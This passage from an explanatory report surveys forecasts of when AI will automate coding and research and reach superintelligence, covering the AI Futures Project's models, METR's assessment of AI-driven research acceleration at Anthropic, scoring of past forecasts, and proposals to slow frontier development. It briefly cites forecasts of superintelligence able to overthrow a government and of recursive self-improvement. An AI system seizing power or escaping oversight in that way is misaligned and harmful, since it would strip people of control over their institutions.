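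Other forecasters extend a trend in AI performance. METR's time horizon, measured at 50% success, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The AI Futures Project first used time horizons to date the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. But nobody knew which time horizon would correspond to such an AI, or whether any would.

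In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, offered a simpler measure, which is how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Their simple model needs only three numbers, and Kokotajlo's median estimates for them were:

- AI currently makes coding 2 times as fast.
- The excess over 1 doubles every 5 months.
- The Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times.

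The model uses the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1, because a speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference. This excess is now 2 − 1 = 1 and has to reach 20 − 1 = 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings. At 5 months per doubling, that is about 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028.

Anyone can redo this calculation with other inputs. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 times, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. The excess over 1, which represents no speed-up, had therefore grown twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the company's newest model was ahead of its long-term trend. A METR study measured much smaller speed-ups, of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought these figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing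 to take part.

| Speed-up now | Doubling time | Speed-up needed | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.5 months | 20 times | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 2 times | 5 months | 20 times | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 5 months | 32 times | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | 20 times | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 times | 5 months | 20 times | 44 months | April 2030 |

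The finishing line has little effect on the arrival date. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, because at that stage the excess is doubling every five months. The doubling time matters much more, since the wait is proportional to it. The present speed-up also matters a lot. It is the only input that people could in principle measure today, but staff surveys and METR's experiment give such different estimates that switching between them moves the arrival date by three years, partly because the staff figures also imply a shorter doubling time.

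The full AI Futures Model lets the doubling time shorten. As AI takes over more coding tasks, it speeds up the research that improves AI, and the model includes this feedback along with trends in research staff and computing power. It calculates the speed-up at which AI alone could do the full range of coding work. The median is 32 times, as the table shows. The model then continues past the Automated Coder to superintelligence. The August version also accounts for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a better method, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

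The forecasts still depend heavily on judgment. Each author chose inputs, ran the model and then adjusted the result. Kokotajlo's final median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. They differed far more on how late it might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070. Lifland had moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%.

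Three versions of the model, which used time horizons, coding speed-up and company revenue, gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which he found striking. Their agreement supports the date less than it seems to, because he guessed the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but concede that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

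The group's next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), came in November, after METR reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It focused on when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, meaning the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Several simple extrapolations put that point between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. These results broadly agree, but much of the evidence behind them comes from inside one company, so an error in what Anthropic's staff reported, or in METR's reading of it, would push several of the dates in the same direction.

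### One person's judgment

Many of the best-known dates come from one person weighing everything they know. For example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 plausible.

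A forecaster who relies on judgment can use evidence that doesn't fit into any model, such as a conversation with a researcher or a sense that a benchmark is misleading. But outsiders can't check how the forecaster weighed that evidence. The forecast may also be too vague to score, as with "by 2030, but plausibly as early as next year," which gives no probability for either date.

Paul Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff appeared earlier, gave a more exact forecast. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development down.

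Company leaders have evidence that others lack, because they see unreleased systems, but they also need to attract investors and staff. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he added that it would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Some people also treat the companies' spending as a forecast, since Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning is circular, because the firms that spend the most often also make the boldest predictions. A firm might also spend heavily on an outcome it thought unlikely, if letting a rival get there first would do it serious harm.

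AI forecasters also read one another's work. Kokotajlo chose his five-month doubling time partly out of respect for two colleagues' opinions, and Metaculus lists the AI Futures Project's November update among the key factors for its question. When several forecasters switch to earlier dates during the same month, they may all be reacting to the same report.

### Where the forecasts stood in late 2026

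On 27 November, Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who expects later dates. Patel asked both the same question, which makes their answers unusually easy to compare. The table lists their answers alongside the other current positions.

| Who and when | Event | Median or stated chance | Spread | Condition |
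|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Model results from February 2027 to mid-2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| The same | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | – | The same |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 (Patel) | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 | – | No substantial slowdown |
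| Erdil, November 2026 (Patel) | The same | 10–20% before 2029 | – | None stated |
| The same | Full automation | 2040 | – | None stated |
| Christiano, November 2026 (Patel) | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year | – | No slowing down |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 (Patel) | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | "Plausibly" 2027 | None stated |
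| Metaculus, December 2026 | General AI, by the site's tests | April 2030 | Middle half March 2028 to October 2036 (in October) | None |
| Toby Ord, 2026 (Forethought) | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away | None stated |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 | Middle half 2039 to 2065 | If it happens before 2100 |
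| The same, without the condition | The same | About 2057 | 20% by 2039, 60% by 2065 | None |
| Amodei, early 2025 (Forethought) | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026 or 2027 | "Almost certainly" by 2030 | None stated |
| Some company leaders, as of early 2026 (Sarma and colleagues) | AGI | Within one to four years | – | None stated |

Medians overstate the differences between these positions for some decisions and understate them for others. It often helps to choose the date by which a plan has to work and compare the chances of arrival by then. For a plan that has to work by about 2030, Kokotajlo's figure is over half and Metaculus's is about half. Erdil's must lie between the 10–20% he gives for the end of 2028 and the 50% he gives for 2040. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The expert panel's figure is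 lower still, since it doesn't reach 20% until 2039.

### Which differences are about definitions

Some of the gaps would disappear if everyone forecast the same event. The AI Futures Project expects the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 but puts the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work by then as low as 35%. The same people made both forecasts on the same day, so the difference comes from the milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people may have in mind when they discuss timelines. They include the first AI system with a particular ability, AI taking over AI research, the point of no return, and the death of everyone.

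Kokotajlo and Erdil forecast the same event by the same date, but they disagree about how AI will develop, and Kokotajlo gave more than twice Erdil's probability. Erdil traces the gap to the "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion that needs only a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. In the strong version, ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil does not think current evidence justifies high confidence that progress would speed up that much. Kokotajlo expects AI research to become fully automated soon, and thinks that faster progress would then remove weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data. Even so, Patel reports that both men think their probabilities are not hugely different and that society needs a plan in either case.

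Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, disagrees with the early forecasts at a different step. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he accepts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the resulting models very different in kind. Someone who shared his view could see AI speed up coding exactly as Kokotajlo's simple model predicts and still not expect superintelligence to follow.

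The expert panel's date may be later than Patel's partly because its definition requires a commercial product, a limit on cost and agreement among experts. But if AI matched the best experts in every field by 2030, it is hard to see why the panel would need until the 2050s to agree that AGI existed. Most of the gap must therefore come from different expectations about how fast AI will improve. Some of it may also come from timing, because the panel answered in spring and Patel changed his mind in the autumn.

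Ord's forecast also differs because he takes into account how much well-informed people disagree, which is part of why his range spans almost a century. He argues that a forecaster who is confident in a narrow range has to assume that peers who disagree are very unlikely to be right. Kokotajlo could answer that some of those peers have not looked closely at the latest evidence. New data about AI would not fully settle their disagreement, because it is also about how much to defer to other people.

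### Five questions to ask about a date

The *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether that prediction can be scored, Lee (2026) points out that it comes without a definition. This is unusual for Benaich, who marks his own predictions each year and counts one as fully correct only if every part of it came true. "AGI 2027" is a good example on which to try a short checklist.

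1. **Which event?** Look for a definition that two people who disagree could both apply. "AGI 2027" has none, so the 2027 edition could count it as a success or a failure. Check whether the event is a laboratory result, a product on sale or a change in the economy.

2. **Which statistic?** A year may be a peak, a median, a mean, one end of a range or a scenario. Ask for the chance of arrival by the date that matters to the plan, and for the 10th and 90th percentiles. "AGI 2027" could express near-certainty or a bold guess.

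3. **Conditional on what?** The panel's 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If the forecaster gives the probability of the condition, multiply by it, as with the panel. If not, treat the date as an answer to a narrower question than "when will it happen?"

4. **Made when?** Use the day on which people answered, which can be years before publication. Patel's view moved by several years in about three months, so a forecast from early 2026 may no longer be what its author believes.

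5. **By whom, and with what interest?** Benaich invests in AI companies. Erdil works for one, and Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, though he gave his forecast as a private citizen. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a slowdown, and early dates make its case more urgent. An interest is a reason to look harder at the argument, but a poor reason to assume that the date is wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous eighteen months, while most forecasters with less to sell had expected too little.

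## Checking how accurate and how stable the forecasts have been

Nobody can score the current forecasts of AGI yet, because most of their dates are in the future. But forecasters have also predicted what AI would be able to do within a year or two, and many of those dates have passed. Comparing these predictions with what happened can show how well forecasters judge the pace of AI progress, though not whether they know how much more progress AGI requires.

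The oldest forecasts of human-level AI did badly, and anyone who planned around the dates predicted in the 1960s would have prepared decades too early. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions going back to 1950. Over a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'.

Later forecasts of test scores instead underestimated progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for skilled forecasters to predict how AI would do on several benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected a score of about 13% by mid-2022 and about 50% by 2025. AI reached 50% in 2022, and progress also exceeded their forecasts for 2023.

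### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025 for their predictions about the state of AI at the end of that year. The research group Epoch AI compared the median predictions with what happened.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
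| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking-competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

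The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks. They badly underestimated revenue, which grew nearly fivefold when many of them had expected it to double or triple. OpenAI also raised its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons from "medium" to "high", which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance of happening.

These forecasters were unusual. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They underestimated the AI industry's revenue by almost half, even though many outsiders would have called them believers in AI hype.

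Other groups did worse. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most over the eighteen months to October 2026, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. His own forecast was also too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the expert panel he had joined. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

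Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a pace about halfway between the old trend and the faster new one, but the faster trend continued. He also had not fully appreciated that on a benchmark where scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. After a rise from 2% to 4%, a forecast of another two percentage points would therefore be far too low.

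The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027.

AI had almost reached the expert panel's year-end forecast for METR's time horizon before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a starting point of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, so the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5 hours implied a little over one doubling in eight months. METR recorded one doubling by 8 May. A single new model caused that jump, and progress could then have paused, but in October Todd still thought AI was on track to reach six hours by the end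 of the year. The expert panel had given even odds of an eight-hour horizon only by 2030.

Not every AI forecast should move earlier. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd notes that they were right. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern about AI and progress on SWE-bench Verified. The forecasts that proved too slow were mainly about tasks with checkable answers and AI companies' sales. A translator or software firm has more reason to adjust for this error than a finance ministry forecasting unemployment.

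### Grading *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*. They compared each measurable prediction for 2025 with what happened and expressed the result as a pace, where 100% means that progress matched the scenario. Their overall estimate was about 65% in February 2026 and about 75% by July, when they had more data. Todd cites a later range of 70–90%.

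The predictions behind the overall figure varied widely in accuracy. SWE-bench Verified scores rose much more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted, reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The time horizon has two grades because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on the published curve, but at 104% of the pace that the forecasters' model should have shown.

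*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and places the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence across all of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing 21 and 33 months by the pace, and counting from April 2025, gives the dates in the table below.

| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
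| 75% | August 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo get the same dates for a pace of 65%, but they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Allowing for that slowdown moved their forecast for the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

*AI 2027* has done well so far for a scenario that many readers thought extreme, but the events graded come from its least unusual part. Its most disputed claim is that automated research will produce years' worth of progress within 2027, and accurate predictions about 2025 are only weak evidence for that. The graders also wrote the scenario, though they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet so that others could check them.

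### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described them as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. This is one of the few company forecasts that can be checked soon.

*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 by the safety research group Redwood Research, proposes a way to check Anthropic's prediction. Under its test, powerful AI should be able to do three things almost entirely without people: AI research, the remote part of scientific research in most fields, and the great majority of remote office jobs. The prediction has failed if AI is clearly incapable of all of these at the start of July 2027. Redwood Research assumed that Anthropic meant odds of about 50%, so a single miss would not discredit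 the company's judgment. Redwood Research itself put the odds of the prediction coming true at about 6%.

Waiting until July 2027 to check the forecast would give planners no warning, so Redwood Research worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to the progress people should see before then. On that timeline, AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times as fast by June and 5 times as fast by September, and it would do all of their work by December.

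Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 times in April 2026 and as much as 12 times in October, which would put them ahead of this schedule. Whether the prediction is on course depends on how far to trust such reports, which is also the main issue in the dispute over METR's findings below. In November, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, but it still gave only a 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028, a deadline six months later than Redwood Research's.

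Redwood Research based its scepticism largely on METR's trend, which projected that the 80% time horizon would reach three hours at the end of 2026. AI reached three hours in May, about seven months earlier than projected. Redwood's sceptical conclusion may still prove right.

As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to eighteen. Anthropic was predicting about two years ahead. Applying the same ratio gives a range of early 2027 to early 2031, though Todd derived the rule from much shorter forecasts.

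### Why good benchmark forecasts may not give good arrival dates

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 scored about as well on their forecasts as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. A year of scoring therefore gave planners no reason to prefer either group's arrival dates.

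One explanation is that two forecasters can expect the same test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose dates for AGI differ largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poorer measure of how close AI is to AGI than Lifland does. Both could forecast every benchmark correctly, and one could still be wrong about the date of AGI by decades.

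Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes real work hard. RE-Bench tests AI research, but its problems are tidy, give quick feedback and rarely involve several jobs at once. A research engineer at an AI company may have to change one part of a program with millions of lines of code without breaking the rest. Epoch AI concludes that a high score on RE-Bench does not imply that AI can automate AI research.

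Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become "more impressive at the rate the short timelines people predict" but useful at the slower rate that others predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey mostly supports him, except possibly on revenue. Customers pay for work they find useful, and they paid almost twice as much as even these optimistic forecasters had expected.

Finally, a forecaster has to choose the threshold that AI must reach, and no benchmark score can show whether the choice was right. Until spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo thought the Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years. He then cut that to one year because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

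### How far the forecasts have moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland revise their forecasts often and in public, so we can measure how stable the forecasts are. The table gives their median forecasts at five dates. Top-expert-dominating AI is a later milestone than the Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, Lifland | Top-expert-dominating AI, Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
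| April 2025 | – | – | 2028 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2029 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | – | – | Around the end of 2027 |

The last entry is approximate because it comes from the group's shared range of 35–65% before 2028. Lifland's dates also moved later and then earlier. He had previously given a 50% chance of AGI by around 2031, but in January 2026 he did not expect even the Automated Coder until 2032.

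The AI Futures Project gave several reasons for the earlier dates in April. METR had revised its time-horizon benchmark, and new models had continued the fast trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. The group also counted as weak evidence that some company researchers they respected had repeated their predictions that automated AI research was coming soon.

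Even a careful forecaster may have to make large revisions. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance must raise that to 100% if it happens and lower it to zero if it doesn't. But a good forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If Kokotajlo expected next month's evidence to make his date earlier, he should make it earlier today. His revisions pass this test over the whole period, since they went in both directions. Those in 2025 made his date later, though all three in 2026 made it earlier.

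Other forecasts move too. The median date in the large surveys of AI researchers moved earlier by thirteen years in one year, and Metaculus' date for general AI moved earlier by about seven months this autumn.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The sharpest recent change in the forecasts followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic had invited METR to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining test results for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewing about fifteen employees.

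METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The main public evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly that score had risen since October 2025 with its earlier rate.

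The estimate depends on which models are compared and how the benchmarks are analysed. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across different methods of analysis, and 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the released models alone would also fit a single jump in ability, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. This matters for planning because a single jump brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, while a faster pace brings distant milestones forward by more than near ones.

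METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where evidence was missing. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. They also note that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the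 public that month, and that its chief executive had called in September for slower progress. Those facts give the company reasons to want its progress to look fast, but METR based its conclusions on the unredacted data.

### What forecasters made of it

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace would require AI to speed up researchers far more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Her estimate has three steps.

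1. A model's ability depends on training computation and on better methods. If both had contributed equally to past progress and only methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of two to three.

2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour. A twofold to threefold improvement then needs four to nine times as much labour.

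3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that some Anthropic staff reported. If faster researchers build better AI, which speeds them up further, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra considers her estimate very uncertain.

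Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures implied AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Three months later, all six members of the group thought one would probably arrive in 2027, and they named METR's report as the biggest reason.

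They also calculated that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Yet the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at only 70–90% of the expected pace. The scenario can look too fast or too slow depending on whether the grader looks at benchmarks and revenue or at how much AI helps researchers.

Mowshowitz was surprised that people found the report surprising, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier, and companies had been describing faster research for months. He thought many people had been wrong not to believe the companies and were now correcting that mistake. If so, part of the November revision came from a more trusted source confirming the companies' earlier claims. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some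 people now expected superintelligence that year.

### Objections to the November forecasts

Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but less than three weeks later he argued that people were revising their forecasts too quickly. One of his objections is that faster AI research does not show that AI will soon surpass experts in every other field. His other objections concern whether AI was the main cause of the faster pace.

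METR ruled out training computation as a major cause, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to estimate that if computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. He expects growth in this computing power to have mattered about as much as AI did.

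Tadepalli also doubts the staff reports. The twelvefold figure came from informal polls that employees answered with emoji on the company's chat system, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Tadepalli, who reviewed METR's report in eight hours instead of a week, suspects that people who have just finished a week's work in a day report that day's speed-up as if it applied to all their work.

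He tests whether the reports are plausible by calculating how many researchers a company would give up to keep a given speed-up. Extra researchers get in one another's way, so on his assumptions working seven times as fast is equivalent to having about 49 times as many people. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. That implies working only 1.3 times as fast, which would raise the overall pace of progress by 10–12%.

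OpenAI's question probably understates the total effect of AI, because it compares the latest models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful. Tadepalli also thinks the true speed-up is higher than 1.3 times, though far below seven. Multiplying his two effects, 1.12 from AI and 1.24 from experiments, gives a pace about 1.4 times as fast. That is below METR's central estimate but within its range, and it equals the result that includes other companies' models.

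He also cites Google DeepMind, whose released models had been far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic six months earlier but had largely caught up by November. DeepMind's own results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI assistance now decided which company led, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. He accepts that its unreleased models may still lag.

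The simplest extrapolation by Lifland and colleagues answers part of the objection about experiments, because it takes the recent pace as given, whatever caused it, and still predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. But the cause affects how long the pace will last. If AI is responsible, progress could keep producing further progress, but if the cause is more experiments, Anthropic has to keep increasing its computing power to maintain the pace. The redacted evidence might show which is responsible, but only METR and Anthropic have seen it.

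The November forecasts therefore depend on a real finding and a disputed explanation. Planners have good reason to take seriously the possibility of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but weaker reason to expect one. METR's report adds little evidence about when superintelligence would follow.

### Comparing the movement with the length of a plan

The agency that began a five-year training programme in January 2026 would have it ready in January 2031. When the programme started, that was one month after Kokotajlo's median date for top-expert-dominating AI. By April it was about a year and a half after the median, and by November about three years after, though the programme had not changed. A director who approved or cancelled it according to the latest median would have changed course before the first trainees had finished a year.

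Since April 2025, his median has twice moved by two years or more, once in each direction, and each move took less than a year. Anyone making a five-year plan should therefore expect several revisions of that size before the plan is complete, and can't know in advance which way they will go. These revisions matter much less to a firm that signs a six-month software contract, because it can look at a new forecast before it renews.

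Planners can compare these revisions with how much error their plan can tolerate. A three-year revision is no reason to redesign a training programme that is worth having whether the AI arrives in 2028 or 2034. But if the programme is worth having only when the AI arrives after 2031, the case for it depends on a forecast that recently moved by three years in ten months. Mowshowitz applies the same test to 2027, judging a plan bad if it assumes that superintelligence cannot come that soon or if it fails when superintelligence takes longer.

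## Allowing for the ways decisions change the date

The forecasts that moved so much in November cover a narrower case than many readers suppose. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it. Until then, its background material had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its members had assumed there would be none. The group now leaves slowdowns out because it thinks a forecast of what is feasible is more informative than a guess about how far others will hold back.

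Planners also need to guess what people will decide, because a government that stops a training run changes the date just as a technical obstacle does.

### From a conditional forecast to an unconditional one

A forecast that assumes no slowdown is conditional, like the expert panel's forecast of 2050, whereas an unconditional forecast allows for everything that might happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that rules out arrival by then. The unconditional chance is 70% of 50%, or 35%. If the slowdown were weaker and left a 10% chance of arrival by then, it would add 30% of 10%, or 3 percentage points, for a total of 38%.

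This calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly. In practice, people are more likely to step in when progress frightens them. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 50% if AI is on course to arrive by 2028 and 10% if it isn't. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 30%, but the chance that AI arrives by 2028 falls to 25%, because most of the slowdowns happen in cases where it would otherwise have arrived by then.

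Metaculus's question has no conditions, so its date of April 2030 already allows for any slowdown its users expect. Part of the gap between that date and the AI Futures Project's could therefore reflect those users' expectations about politics.

### Money and chips

Investment brings the date forward by paying for computing power, and a financial downturn would push it back. Sarma and colleagues rate both investment and computing power as robust signals of where AI is heading, but warn that computing power alone does not produce capability and that investors can create bubbles.

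In Kokotajlo's simple model, a downturn that lengthened the doubling time of the coding speed-up from five months to eight would delay the Automated Coder from May 2028 to June 2029. Nobody knows how much a downturn would lengthen the doubling time, and chips companies had already installed would keep working.

Export rules affect one country's developers at a time. Since 19 November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month, the US has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely. Slowing Chinese developers would not necessarily delay the first superintelligence, which could well be American. It might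 also make an American slowdown easier, since a country with a longer lead can wait longer without being overtaken.

### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026). Later that month, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* reported that no new laws had followed by early December (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

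In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for the most advanced developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block training or releases, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

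Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 further staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards work, including several of the most senior capabilities researchers. Losing those researchers could slow capabilities work more than the 14-day wait does.

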